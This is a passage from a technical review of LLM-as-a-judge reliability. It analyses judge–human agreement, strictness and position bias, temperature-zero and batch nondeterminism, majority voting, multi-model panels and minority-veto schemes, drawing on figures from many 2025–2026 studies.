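Judges with similar accuracy can treat borderline texts in opposite ways. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) tested 60 combinations of model, prompt and scale, and accuracy ranged only from 92.7% to 98.3%. But on a subset of "near-agreement" items, the leniency rate was 0% for GPT-5.5 and two other models, and 100% for Gemini 3.7 Flash. The average leniency rate was also lower with a long, detailed prompt (52.4%) than with a basic one (81.3%).

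*EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of how chatbots behave in personal conversations, contains the largest comparison of yes-or-no judges on the same items. Its rules prohibit behaviour such as flattering users, claiming human experiences, or using "engagement hooks" to prolong a conversation. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each judged whether replies broke particular rules, with one run per item at temperature zero. All three returned usable verdicts on 89,866 items.

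Pairs of judges agreed on 74.3–86.4% of items, with kappas from 0.49 to 0.72. On the engagement-hook rule, GPT-5.4 flagged violations in 79.3% of replies and Claude Opus 4.6 in 49.3%, with a kappa of 0.39. These figures imply that the two disagreed on about 31% of replies, and that GPT-5.4 flagged the violation in nearly all of those cases. Two judges with these rates could not have a kappa above about 0.40, so their disagreement on this rule seems to be almost entirely a difference in strictness.

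Strictness explains less of the disagreement across all the rules. GPT-5.4 found violations in about 53% of items and Claude in about 46%, a gap of 7 points, but they disagreed on 22%. Some of the rest arises because their relative strictness varies from rule to rule, and a little may be random.

These disagreements hardly affected the ranking of the chatbots. Each judge ranked 29 entries, and the rank correlation between any two judges was at least 0.96. But a chatbot's violation rate depended on the judge, so rates from different judges are not comparable. For example, Claude Opus 5.5 broke the rules in 28.5% of checks according to Claude Opus 4.6 and 41.2% according to GPT-5.4.

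### Different interpretations and biases

Huang and colleagues revised their instructions until Claude Opus 4.6's verdicts matched their own understanding of each rule. They suggest that other models may interpret the same wording differently, which would help explain why GPT-5.4 agreed less with the human annotators. Any developer who refines a prompt with one judge and then switches to another could have the same problem.

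People also interpret criteria differently. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three examiners graded essays from the Thai bar exam. They disagreed over three answers, which one examiner scored at only 1 or 2 and the other two scored higher. Of 23 LLM judges, 22 leaned towards the higher scores. Random variation would not produce such a one-sided split. But this agreement doesn't prove the low marks wrong, since models trained on similar text may share an interpretation.

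*Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* (Song, Zheng and Xu, 2026) shows that judges can agree because they overlook the same thing. Claude 4.5 Opus, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 scored writing from 1 to 10. All three gave more than 9 to an investor pitch for a company offering for-profit school tutoring in China, although China had banned that business in 2021. When they had to recall relevant knowledge and write their own scoring criteria first, Claude gave the pitch 6.5 and GPT-5.1 gave it 3.7, but Gemini still gave it 9.9.

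When each judge wrote its own criteria, the correlation between their scores fell to about 0.24. Giving them the same names for the qualities to score, with no further guidance, restored 62% of the total agreement. Song and colleagues conclude that much of the original agreement came from the judges attending to the same surface features, such as formatting and a confident tone. The pitch supports this, but the fall in correlation is weaker evidence, because judges with different criteria are answering different questions. The fall does show that agreement between judges depends heavily on shared criteria.

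Judges may also favour models from their own company. Claude Opus 4.6 found fewer violations than GPT-5.4 for every chatbot that Huang and colleagues tested, and the gap was 5.6 points wider for Anthropic's models than for the others. Favouritism does not explain all of this, because the gap also tended to be wider for other companies' models with few violations. After allowing for that, Huang and colleagues estimated the remaining difference for the Claude Opus models at about 4 points.

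### Repeatability without human agreement

The broadest evidence that stable judges can be wrong comes from Norman and colleagues, who evaluated 21 judges from nine providers on three benchmarks of pairwise verdicts, collecting about 541,000 judgments at temperature zero. Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, mentioned earlier, were stable across repeated runs on MT-Bench, with alphas of 0.992 and 0.988. But swapping the order of the two responses changed 18.9% of Qwen's verdicts and 12.2% of Gemini's.

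The problem was worse on JudgeBench, a set of 350 difficult pairs with objectively correct answers, where swapping the order changed 36.7% of Qwen's verdicts. Qwen's self-agreement was slightly higher than Claude Opus 4.6's (0.979 versus 0.974), but its kappa against the correct labels was much lower (0.289 versus 0.875). Self-agreement alone would give no reason to prefer Claude. A judge giving a yes-or-no verdict on a single text can't have this kind of position bias, so these percentages don't apply to it, but it can repeat other mistakes just as reliably.

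Tiwari (2026) found a similar gap in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, a much smaller study of two judges that run on a local computer, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. The judges scored each of 300 responses three times, on a scale from 0 to 100. The responses came from a small version of GPT-2, a 2019 model, answering 100 questions. Nine people scored the same responses.

| | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
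|---|---|---|
| Same score in all three runs | 97.3% | 92.3% |
| Correlation with the average human score | 0.275 | 0.340 |
| Average difference from the human score, in points | 27.7 | 18.6 |
| Average excess over the human score, in points | 23.0 | 9.5 |

Human disagreement can't explain these results, because the average correlation between two annotators was 0.967. Leniency explains some of the difference in points, especially for Llama, but it doesn't explain the low correlations, because adding the same number of points to every score leaves a correlation unchanged. The judges must also have ranked the responses differently from people. Llama's correlation with human scores was 0.592 on factual questions and 0.026 on mathematics.

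Both judges are small, old models, and their scores were not binary, so the study provides little evidence of how well current judges agree with people.

### Ties and chance correction on MT-Bench

Norman and colleagues also report that correcting for chance lowers judges' agreement with humans on MT-Bench by 34 to 41 percentage points. They say a judge with 85% agreement has a kappa of only about 0.48, because the three possible verdicts (first response, second response or tie) are about equally common.

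The arithmetic doesn't support this explanation. With three equally common labels, chance agreement is one-third, and 85% agreement gives a kappa of 0.78. With two, the same agreement gives 0.70. A kappa of 0.48 would require chance agreement of about 71%, so one label would have to be much more common than the others.

The more likely explanation, given earlier, is that the raw figure leaves out ties and kappa includes them. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), which introduced MT-Bench, reports data that fit this explanation. On the first question of each conversation, GPT-4 agreed with human experts 85% of the time when ties were excluded and 66% when they were included. With one-third agreement expected by chance, 66% gives a kappa of 0.49. Including ties therefore accounts for about 19 points of the drop from 0.85 to 0.49, and correcting for chance accounts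 for about 17.

The other two benchmarks have no ties, so they provide a further check. With two equally common labels, kappa should be lower than raw agreement by 1 − raw agreement. The table compares this prediction with the published gap, averaged over the 21 judges.

| Benchmark | Average agreement | Predicted gap (points) | Published gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 91% | 9 | 10 |
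| JudgeBench | 79% | 21 | 24 |
| MT-Bench, without ties in the agreement figure | 83% | 17 | 39 |

Correcting for chance explains nearly all of the gap on RewardBench and JudgeBench but less than half of it on MT-Bench. Norman and colleagues are still right that raw agreement makes judges look better than they are. On JudgeBench, for example, Llama 3.3 70B agrees with the correct labels 66.4% of the time, but its kappa is 0.283.

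Ties have a large effect on agreement because judges and people use them differently. In *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (2025), GPT-4.1 called a tie on only 4.25% of single-turn queries and often chose a winner where people had called a tie. Agreement also depends on how ties are scored. In *Single- vs. Dual-Prompt Dialogue Generation with LLMs for Job Interviews* (2025), GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 agreed on 30.5% of one set of comparisons when a tie counted as a separate answer, and on 86.5% when a tie by either judge counted as agreement.

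### Human disagreement as a limit

When two people give opposite verdicts on an item, a judge can match only one of them. Suppose two annotators agree on a share h of the items, and the judge matches them on a share a of those. On the other items it matches exactly one annotator, so:

average agreement with the annotators = h × a + (1 − h) / 2

If two annotators agree on a fraction h of items, a judge's average agreement with them can't exceed (1 + h) / 2, even if it matches them every time they agree. For example, if they agree on 70% of items, the limit is 85%.

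This limit is higher than the annotators' agreement with each other, so a judge can agree with people more than people agree among themselves. In *Judge's Verdict*, Han, Titericz and colleagues (2025) compared how 54 judges and three expert annotators graded 1,994 answers as wrong, partly right or right. The average kappa between annotators was 0.801, and the best judge's average kappa with them was 0.813. Han and colleagues call the four judges that agreed unusually closely with the annotators "super-consistent". They consider whether these judges are more reliable than individual people or oversimplify.

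A judge can agree with human annotators more than they agree with each other just by tending to side with the majority, so neither explanation is necessary. Suppose three annotators give binary verdicts and split two to one on 30% of items. Any two of them agree on 80% of items on average, but a judge that always gives the majority verdict agrees with each annotator on 90% on average. Siding with the majority may be desirable for an exam with a marking scheme, but less so for content moderation, where the minority may have noticed something the others missed.

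Human agreement on binary labels can be low. *Beyond Social Pressure* (Au and Noronha, 2026) tested whether models abandon a position under philosophical argument. In one item, a model is first asked whether avoiding harm is one of its stable values. A user then cites the philosopher Daniel Dennett to argue that such commitments are stories told after the fact. GPT-4o compared the model's answers and judged whether it had held its position or at least partly given way.

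Two people who labelled the same 30 items agreed on 70% of them, with a kappa of 0.395. The judge's kappas with the two people were 0.405 and 0.469. Au and Noronha conclude that ambiguity near the boundary is the main source of error, rather than a systematic failure of the judge. In a sample of 152 items with three labels (held, partly gave way and fully gave way), only 2.6% of the judge's labels were at the opposite extreme from the human label.

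The evidence for this conclusion is weak. With 30 items, the true human–human kappa could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.7. Similar kappas also don't show that the judge and the annotators had trouble with the same items. If chance agreement was also about one half for the judge, the judge disagreed with the average annotator on roughly 28% of items. Of those 28 points, 15 would come from items on which the annotators disagreed with each other, and the other 13 from items on which both annotators disagreed with the judge.

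On other tasks, people agree more and judges often come close to them. Huang and colleagues collected two sets of human labels for their conversation rules. *BLUEX v2* (2026) used binary criteria to grade answers to Brazilian university entrance exams.

| Task | Human–human kappa | Judge–human kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Holding a position under argument, 30 items (Au and Noronha) | 0.40 | 0.41–0.47 |
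| Conversation rules, first set, 90 items (Huang and colleagues) | 0.76 | 0.60–0.72 |
| Conversation rules, second set, 180 items (Huang and colleagues) | 0.73 | 0.44–0.65 |
| Exam criteria, 200 items (*BLUEX v2*) | 0.82 | 0.64–0.69 |
| Accuracy of answers, three labels (Han and colleagues) | 0.80 | up to 0.81 |

In the first set of conversation labels, Claude Opus 4.6 had a kappa of 0.71 with the annotators and Gemini 3.1 Pro had 0.72, both close to the kappa between humans. In *CulturalRiddles* (2026), a benchmark of riddles from many cultures, judges had an agreement of 0.79–0.81 with human annotators on whether an answer was correct, again close to the agreement between people.

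When human reviewers rarely disagree, their disagreements can't fully explain why a judge does worse. The two reviewers in *BLUEX v2* agreed on 94.5% of criteria, so an ideal judge could have reached about 97% agreement with them. The judge averaged about 88%. By the formula above, roughly three-quarters of its disagreements were on criteria where both reviewers gave the opposite verdict. Most of its errors were too lenient, so a stricter cut-off might correct some of them.

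### Judge errors and ambiguous items

If several careful people agree on an item and the judge doesn't, the judge has probably made an error, but if the people are split, the item or the criterion is probably ambiguous. Two people labelled every item in Huang and colleagues' second set of labels, so we can make this comparison for each rule. Applying the formula to the published agreement rates shows how many times each judge matched the two annotators when they agreed with each other.

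| Rule (20 items each) | Both annotators agreed | Claude Opus 4.6 matched | GPT-5.4 matched | Gemini 3.1 Pro matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented personal details | 19 | 19 | 18 | 17 |
| Speech that imitates a human | 15 | 14 | 10 | 14 |
| Flattery | 18 | 13 | 12 | 12 |
| Engagement hooks | 19 | 16 | 11 | 15 |
| All nine rules (180 items) | 156 | 136 | 117 | 131 |

For speech that imitates a human, Claude and Gemini each matched the annotators on 14 of the 15 items where the annotators agreed, so most of their disagreement with people on this rule was unavoidable. A clearer rule would probably help more than a better judge. For engagement hooks, the annotators agreed on 19 of 20 items, but GPT-5.4 matched them on only 11 of those 19. It also found many more violations than Claude did, so its cut-off is probably too strict.

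Flattery is the most worrying case because the judges seem to share an interpretation that differs from people's. The two annotators agreed on 18 of 20 items, but no judge matched them on more than 13 of those 18. The three judges agreed with one another better on flattery than on most other rules, with kappas of 0.68 to 0.82 in the full comparison, so a panel of them would probably repeat the mistake. The counts are rough, with only 20 items per rule, and two annotators can agree on a wrong answer.

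Across all nine rules, Claude disagreed with an annotator in 64 of 360 comparisons. Ambiguity accounted for a substantial part of this disagreement, but less than half. In 24 of the 64 comparisons, the two annotators had disagreed with each other, so Claude had to disagree with one of them. The other 40 came from 20 items where both annotators gave the opposite verdict to Claude.

Other studies also find a mixture of ambiguity and error. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared 13 models with one human annotator at a time, and used two other annotators to decide whether each text was clear or ambiguous. In studies where human agreement was relatively high, the models agreed with the annotator on about 89% of the clear texts and 66% of the ambiguous ones. The paper attributes much of the disagreement to ambiguity in the texts or the labelling instructions. But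 ambiguity doesn't easily explain why the models also disagreed with the annotator on about 11% of the clear texts.

In *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026), GPT-4-turbo agreed with human ratings of code summaries significantly less than people agreed with each other. The gap appeared on every criterion, even for summaries on which people nearly agreed. Averaging clear and contested items together can hide such errors, because contested items also lower agreement among people, which makes the judge look closer to the human standard than it is.

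When human labels are unavailable, disagreement between judges can help identify difficult items. In *CulturalRiddles*, people disagreed more often about answers on which two judges disagreed. However, disagreement can't reveal mistakes that the judges share. Individual judges in that study rejected 25–29% of answers that people had accepted as valid alternatives to the expected one, compared with about 5% of answers that people had simply labelled correct. The alternatives look ambiguous when compared only with the reference answer, but rejecting them is an error because people had accepted them.

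Human labels can also be wrong. In the original MT-Bench study, researchers showed people GPT-4's judgment when it differed from their own. They considered it reasonable in 75% of these cases and were willing to change their choice in 34%. Some of the disagreement may therefore have come from human oversight, and some from comparisons with two defensible answers. But people may also defer to a fluent explanation, so the 34% does not reliably estimate how often they were wrong.

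## What temperature zero and majority votes repair

Evaluators who want steadier verdicts usually set the judge's temperature to zero, so that it always picks the most likely token, or run it several times and keep the most common verdict. Some also add other models to the vote, hoping to cancel the biases of any single judge. Temperature zero and repeated runs of one judge reduce only random variation, so they cannot correct a judge that is too strict or misreads the criterion.

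### What temperature zero fixes

Lowering the temperature pushes a judge's yes-probabilities towards 0 or 1, so the judge agrees with itself more often. Lee and colleagues showed this in a small test of Llama-2 7B on some of their harmlessness texts. They also converted the judge's scores from 1 to 10 into yes or no and compared them with its yes-or-no verdicts.

| Temperature | Alpha between repeated yes-or-no verdicts | Alpha between yes-or-no verdicts and converted scores |
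|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.53 | 0.06 |
| 0.7 | 0.67 | 0.15 |
| 0.4 | 0.78 | 0.15 |
| 0.1 | 0.96 | 0.21 |

Lowering the temperature to 0.1 made the judge repeat nearly all its verdicts, but they remained only weakly related to the scores it gave the same texts.

Temperature zero also hides how doubtful a verdict is. A judge that answers directly returns "yes" every time whether the probability of "yes" is 0.51 or 0.99. Ten runs at temperature 1 would usually distinguish the two, giving a mix of answers in the first case and ten "yes" answers in the second. Rewording the prompt can still change a doubtful verdict, as described earlier.

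If the judge reasons before it answers, its verdict at temperature zero may differ from the one it gives most often when sampled. Suppose the reasoning can open in three ways. The most likely opening has a probability of 40% and leads to "yes", while the other two have 30% each and lead to "no". At temperature zero the judge always takes the most likely opening and answers "yes", although 60% of sampled runs would end in "no".

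### Why hosted judges still vary

Most people use a judge through a provider's servers, where a temperature of zero does not guarantee identical output. This is because computers round the result of every addition to a fixed number of digits, so the order of the additions can change the total. With three significant digits, adding 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 from left to right gives 100, because each 0.4 is lost in rounding, while adding the two small numbers first gives 101.

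A server processes requests from many users in batches, and it may order its sums differently for a batch of ten than for a batch of eleven. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that the computation can be deterministic for a given batch, but the same request may land in a different batch each time. Researchers at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab identified this as the main cause of the variation in September 2025. They trace it to server load, which determines the batch size, in a passage quoted by Willison (2025). One user's verdict can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service. Fixing the random seed doesn't help, because the seed controls the draw between tokens, not the arithmetic behind their probabilities.

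These rounding differences are tiny, so at temperature zero they change a token only when the top two candidates have almost the same score (*How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, 2026). *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that the variation in token probabilities was negligible for probabilities near 0 or 1 but significant for those between 0.2 and 0.8. For a judge that answers directly, rounding therefore mainly affects verdicts that were already uncertain. A judge that writes several hundred words of reasoning is more susceptible, since a near-tie at any word can change the rest of the text.

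Providers could remove the problem with software that adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch, but this software is slower. In a test in *LLM-42* (2026), a server handling eleven requests produced 931 tokens per second normally and about 415 when one request required deterministic output. *LLM-42* suggests that few production systems offer the method because of this slowdown. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) reports that some serving software has begun to adopt it.

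In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan measured how much variation remains at temperature zero. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini each compared pairs of responses to 29 questions, 50 times per question at temperature 1 and ten times at temperature zero. The flip rate is the share of runs that departed from the judge's most common verdict on a question. Lowering the temperature from 1 to zero reduced the flip rate from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini.

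Yagubyan attributes the remaining flips to the provider's servers. The experiment can't establish this because it also randomized which response the judge read first, so position bias could have caused flips too. On one question, GPT-4.1-mini's flip rate at temperature zero was 50%, about the rate expected from a judge that always picked the response in the same position.

### How a vote works

Wang, Wei and colleagues introduced self-consistency voting in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) to solve arithmetic and other reasoning problems. The model works through a problem step by step several times, at a temperature above zero so that the reasoning varies. The evaluator then discards the reasoning and keeps the most common final answer. With a judge, the evaluator collects verdicts instead of answers and uses an odd number of runs so that a yes-or-no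 vote can't tie.

Voting works better for arithmetic than for yes-or-no verdicts. Suppose a model solves a problem correctly in 40% of runs and gives each of six wrong answers in 10%. The correct answer is the most common, so with enough runs it will almost certainly win the vote. On a yes-or-no question, a judge that is right in 40% of runs gives the same wrong answer in the other 60%, so a vote over many runs will almost certainly pick the wrong answer.

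If a judge gives its usual verdict with probability p, and its runs are independent, then the chance that a vote of three returns that verdict is:

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

The first term covers three matching runs, and the second covers the three ways two runs can outvote one. The same reasoning extends to more runs. The percentages below are calculated, not measured.

| Chance of the usual verdict in one run | Vote of 3 | Vote of 5 | Vote of 11 |
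|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 65% | 68% | 75% |
| 70% | 78% | 84% | 92% |
| 80% | 90% | 94% | 99% |
| 90% | 97% | 99% | over 99.9% |

Majority voting works well when the judge clearly leans toward one verdict, but poorly on the closely split items that cause most of the inconsistency. If the judge gives one verdict on 60% of runs, a vote of eleven runs still returns the other verdict a quarter of the time, and two separate votes of eleven contradict each other 37% of the time. The vote would need about 65 runs to return the more common verdict 95% of the time. If the judge is split 50-50, the result is a coin toss no matter how many runs the vote includes.

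The usual verdict may also be wrong. If a judge is right in 40% of runs on an item, a majority vote over three runs is right 35% of the time, and one over eleven runs is right 25% of the time. Voting therefore raises accuracy across a test set only if the gains on items the judge usually gets right outweigh the losses on items it usually gets wrong.

When a judge answers directly, a majority vote over very many runs would give the same verdict as a single run at temperature zero, because both select the more probable answer. Voting can give a different verdict if the judge reasons first, since it draws on many lines of reasoning instead of one.

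### Keeping the count instead of the verdict

An evaluator who runs a judge several times can also keep the share of runs that said yes. The Spearman–Brown formula, from psychological testing, estimates how reliable that average is:

reliability of an average of k runs = kα / (1 + (k − 1)α)

Here α is Krippendorff's alpha between single runs. The formula works because averaging k runs divides the random variance by k and leaves the real differences between items unchanged. The next table applies the formula to the SummaC alphas given earlier. These figures are also calculated, and nobody has checked them by experiment.

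| Judge | Alpha between single runs | Estimated reliability of a three-run average | Runs needed to reach 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.33 | 0.59 | 9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 0.63 | 0.83 | 3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.79 | 0.92 | 2 |

The estimates apply to the averaged yes-rate, not to a majority verdict, which can be much less reliable. Suppose a judge always says yes on a sixth of the items, always says no on another sixth, and answers at random on the rest. Its alpha is 0.33, like Llama's. After nine runs, the yes-rates are 1 for the first group, 0 for the second and mostly near 0.5 for the others, and their reliability is about 0.82. But a majority vote on the random items is still random, so the alpha between two separate nine-run votes is still 0.33. Reporting only "yes" also hides a close count, such as five to four, that would give the user a reason to have a person look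 at the item.

Lee and colleagues tested averaging on scores from 1 to 5. They sampled five scores per text at temperature 1 and measured how well the average correlated with a score from GPT-4-Turbo. The correlation rose from 0.42 to 0.52 for Llama-2 on harmlessness and from 0.23 to 0.35 for Tulu-2-DPO on conciseness. Mistral, already the most consistent judge, gained at most 0.05 on any criterion. The gains show that averaging removed noise, but not that it moved the scores closer to human opinion, because the comparison was with another model.

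Zephyr also gained little, which Lee and colleagues attribute to its low self-agreement. That explanation seems backwards, because averaging removes random variation and so should help a judge with low self-agreement the most.

### Accuracy on SummaC

Haldar and Hockenmaier test both remedies most directly on a binary task. For each of their three judges on SummaC, they compared single runs at temperature 0.6, a majority vote of three such runs, and a run with sampling switched off (equivalent to temperature zero). The figures are balanced accuracy against the human labels, in percent, and "±" marks the standard deviation between single runs.

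| Judge | Single run | Vote of three | No sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 59.1 ± 2.06 | 61.4 | 58.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 69.8 ± 0.50 | 72.3 | 69.3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 79.4 ± 0.32 | 80.6 | 79.2 |

The majority vote of three runs was 1.2 to 2.5 points more accurate than an average single run, and for DeepSeek and Qwen it also beat the best of the three. These gains are much smaller than the gain from choosing a better judge. A single run of Qwen was 18 points more accurate than a vote of three runs by Llama.

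These gains also give a rough idea of how far to trust a two-to-one vote. When three runs split, the vote gains a third of a correct verdict over an average run if the majority is right, and loses a third if the majority is wrong. Voting therefore adds one point of accuracy for every three points by which correct majorities outnumber incorrect ones among the split summaries. If both the verdicts and the human labels divided evenly between yes and no, the majority was right on about 57% of the split summaries for Llama, 61% for Qwen and 63% for DeepSeek, which is not much better than guessing. Lopsided verdicts would mean fewer splits and a higher success rate on them.

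Haldar and Hockenmaier conclude that switching off sampling makes a judge repeatable but less accurate, but their evidence for the loss of accuracy is weak. Compared with a single sampled run, temperature zero lowered the score by 0.7 points for Llama, 0.5 for DeepSeek and 0.2 for Qwen, and none of these losses exceeded the standard deviation between runs. If sampling made no difference, all three scores would still move in the same direction one time in four. The results are better evidence that voting helps, since temperature zero scored clearly below the majority vote, by 1.4 to 3.0 points, although the vote takes three times as many runs.

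Compared with a single run, Llama was more accurate with a vote of three but less accurate without sampling. This is odd because, if Llama answered directly, as the template requires, the vote should have moved its verdicts part of the way towards those it gives without sampling. This could happen if Llama leaned slightly towards the wrong answer on many summaries. A vote of three would hardly change those verdicts, while a run without sampling would get all of them wrong. The result could also be due to chance, given how much Llama's accuracy varied between runs.

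### How many runs a vote needs

Yagubyan used the 50 runs per question at temperature 1 to estimate how many runs a vote needs to match the majority verdict over all 50. A single run matched it 86.6% of the time. Reaching 90% took a vote of three runs, and reaching 95% took eleven.

Three runs would be enough for a 95% match, rather than eleven, if every question had the average flip rate of 13.6%. But the flips were concentrated in about half the questions. On 14 of them the flip rate averaged 2.9%, and three runs were enough for a 95% match. On the other 15 it averaged 23.6%, and a 90% match took 15 runs, while even 50 runs did not reliably reach 95%. Running every question eleven times therefore uses eight more runs than needed on each of the easier questions and is still too few for the hardest ones.

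This study used the judge's own leaning as its target and did not check whether that leaning was correct. The figure of eleven may also not carry over to yes-or-no verdicts on one text, because the judges compared pairs of responses of deliberately similar quality, which makes flips more likely.

Majority voting changes few labels when judges are more consistent. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026), a Claude Opus judge and a GPT judge each labelled more than 2,200 answers three times. Opus gave the same label all three times for 99.8% of the answers, and GPT did so for 99.3%, so a majority vote could have changed at most 22 labels across both judges.

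Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, measured how much repeated runs help when a judge is consistent but inaccurate. They ran several judges repeatedly at temperature 0.7 on LLMBar, a set of 419 pairwise comparisons designed to mislead. They then estimated the correlation between errors in different runs, which is 0 if the runs err independently and 1 if they all err on the same comparisons. It was 0.94 to 0.97 for the Qwen3 judges and 0.66 to 0.71 for the MiniMax judges. The smallest judge, Qwen3-1.7B, was right on 46.3% of comparisons with one run, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. Using five runs instead of one added about eight correct answers, and the judge still did worse than random guessing.

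For repeated runs of one judge, this error correlation is nearly the same as self-agreement. It has the same formula as alpha, with right and wrong verdicts in place of yes and no, so a high value means that the judge repeats its verdicts, including the wrong ones. On LLMBar, predictions that treated the runs as independent missed the actual accuracy of the votes by a median of 7.8 points, while predictions that allowed for the correlation missed by 0.8.

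### Panels of different models

If one judge repeats its mistakes, a panel of different judges can help by offsetting differences in strictness. In the cut-off example, judges give a text the same internal score but apply different cut-offs. A majority vote of three then always matches the verdict of the judge with the middle cut-off, so an unusually strict or lenient judge cannot change the result on its own.

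*Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026) comes close to this case. Its three judges decided whether answers satisfied individual assertions. Claude Opus 4.6 passed 63.5% of the assertions, GPT-5.4 passed 53.6% and Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 41.7%. The published overlaps imply that Claude passed nearly everything that either of the others passed, so when GPT-5.4 and Gemini disagreed, Claude almost always cast the deciding vote for a pass. The panel was stricter than Claude and more lenient than Gemini, but the vote provides no evidence that this level of strictness was right.

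*How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* combined two to five judges on sentiment and toxicity and measured their average bias. Adding the second judge reduced bias the most, and adding more than three helped little. Bias was lower still when the judges on a panel also differed in other settings, such as the prompt or the rating scale.

The case for larger panels rests on a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. If every voter is more likely to be right than wrong, and all vote independently, then the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the number of voters grows. Language models do not meet the second condition. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine judges from seven model families on whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 human annotators.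 Kohli estimated how many independent votes the panel was worth:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Here k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the panel was equivalent to 9 / 4.13, or about 2.2, independent votes. Adding judges with the same correlation could not raise this above 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. Independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. When all nine gave the same answer, it was wrong 9% of the time.

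Judges could err together just because some items are difficult. Kohli allowed for this by grouping items by how much people disagreed about them. Difficulty measured this way explained only 7% of the panel's shortfall in accuracy, or 13.5% with finer groups. The true share could be larger, because human disagreement is an imperfect guide to which items are difficult for models. People also share errors, but less than the models do. By the same measure, the human annotators were worth 4.0 to 5.8 votes on Kohli's three datasets.

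*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared hundreds of models on standard tests and found that the more accurate ones had more strongly correlated errors. Replacing a panel's members with better models may therefore make each vote more accurate but the votes less independent.

The next table compares panels of judges with their individual members. The sentence-pair tasks and the choice between two explanations come from Kohli. The advertising tasks come from *LLMAdBench* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026), in which eight frontier judges predicted which of two placements of an advertisement people would prefer, with ties allowed. The last row comes from the psychosis study described earlier, in which three judges answered seven yes-or-no questions about each reply.

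| Task | Panel | Best single judge | Average single judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs, MNLI (accuracy) | 72.0% | 71.8% | 67.5% |
| Sentence pairs, SNLI (accuracy) | 77.7% | 84.2% | not reported |
| Choice between two explanations (accuracy) | 88.7% | 91.2% | not reported |
| Advertisements with a "sponsored" label (accuracy) | 47.9% | 48.1% | 46.4% |
| Advertisements without a label (accuracy) | 50.4% | 50.3% | 48.7% |
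| Psychosis criteria (kappa with human consensus) | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.66 |

No panel clearly beat its best member, and on two tasks the best member was well ahead. But nobody can identify the best judge without correct labels, and a panel did better than the average judge wherever the figures allow a comparison. A panel is therefore a useful safeguard against picking a poor judge when there are no labels, though someone who has labels may do better to use them to choose a single judge. Giving better judges more weight in the vote adds little. The established weighting methods Kohli tried closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent voters, even with access to the correct answers.

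The advertising results show that disagreement between judges is not enough to make a vote effective. The eight judges often disagreed, with an average kappa of only about 0.4 with one another, but they all tended to avoid calling ties. For labelled advertisements, no judge recognised more than 29% of the pairs that people had called equal, and GPT-5.4 recognised under 4%. A vote can't correct this, because most of the judges rarely call a tie. A small Qwen3 model that Ai and colleagues trained on human preferences reached 50.5% with labels and 55.8% without, higher than any individual judge or the panel.

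The clinical panel did not make up for a vague question either. Its kappa with the human consensus was 0.97 on whether a reply failed to suggest professional help, but 0.34 on whether the reply encouraged or embellished a delusion.

Yang and colleagues also had pairs of judges debate their verdicts for up to three rounds. A debate between Qwen3-4B and the stronger GLM-5.1 ended with the right verdict on 89.7% of LLMBar comparisons, an improvement of 24 points over the first round. But GLM-5.1 scored 90.0% alone, so the debate was no more accurate than the stronger judge by itself. The software also replaced unreadable answers with a default verdict or the previous one and did not record how often, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the debate itself.

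Shared errors matter most when a panel checks facts without a source, because several judges may accept the same plausible falsehood. *JuryProbe* (2026) estimates when a panel's agreement is likely to be misleading, then sends risky "accept" verdicts to a separate check against evidence instead of adding more judges.

### Letting a minority reject

A majority vote also fails when most judges are too lenient. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) asked 14 models to judge feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by students. Human experts had labelled the feedback from six of the systems that wrote it and found about 7.5% invalid. Most judges accepted at least 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback.

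A majority vote caught 19.2% of the invalid items. If each judge had independently caught 20% of them, a majority vote would have caught only about 1%. The actual figure is close to a single judge's rate, which suggests that the judges mostly caught the same items.

Jain and colleagues propose a minority veto, which rejects an item if at least four of the 14 judges call it invalid. The veto caught 30.9% of the invalid feedback and still accepted 95.5% of the valid feedback. It also improved estimates of how much of each system's feedback was valid. The largest error for any of the six systems was 2.8 points, compared with 4.8 for the majority vote.

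Majority voting had an error of 14.8 points before the researchers repaired missing and badly formatted verdicts. The majority rule treats too few "valid" votes as a rejection, so missing verdicts made rejection more likely. They hardly affected the veto, which counts only explicit rejections. Part of the apparent weakness of majority voting therefore came from how the data were handled.

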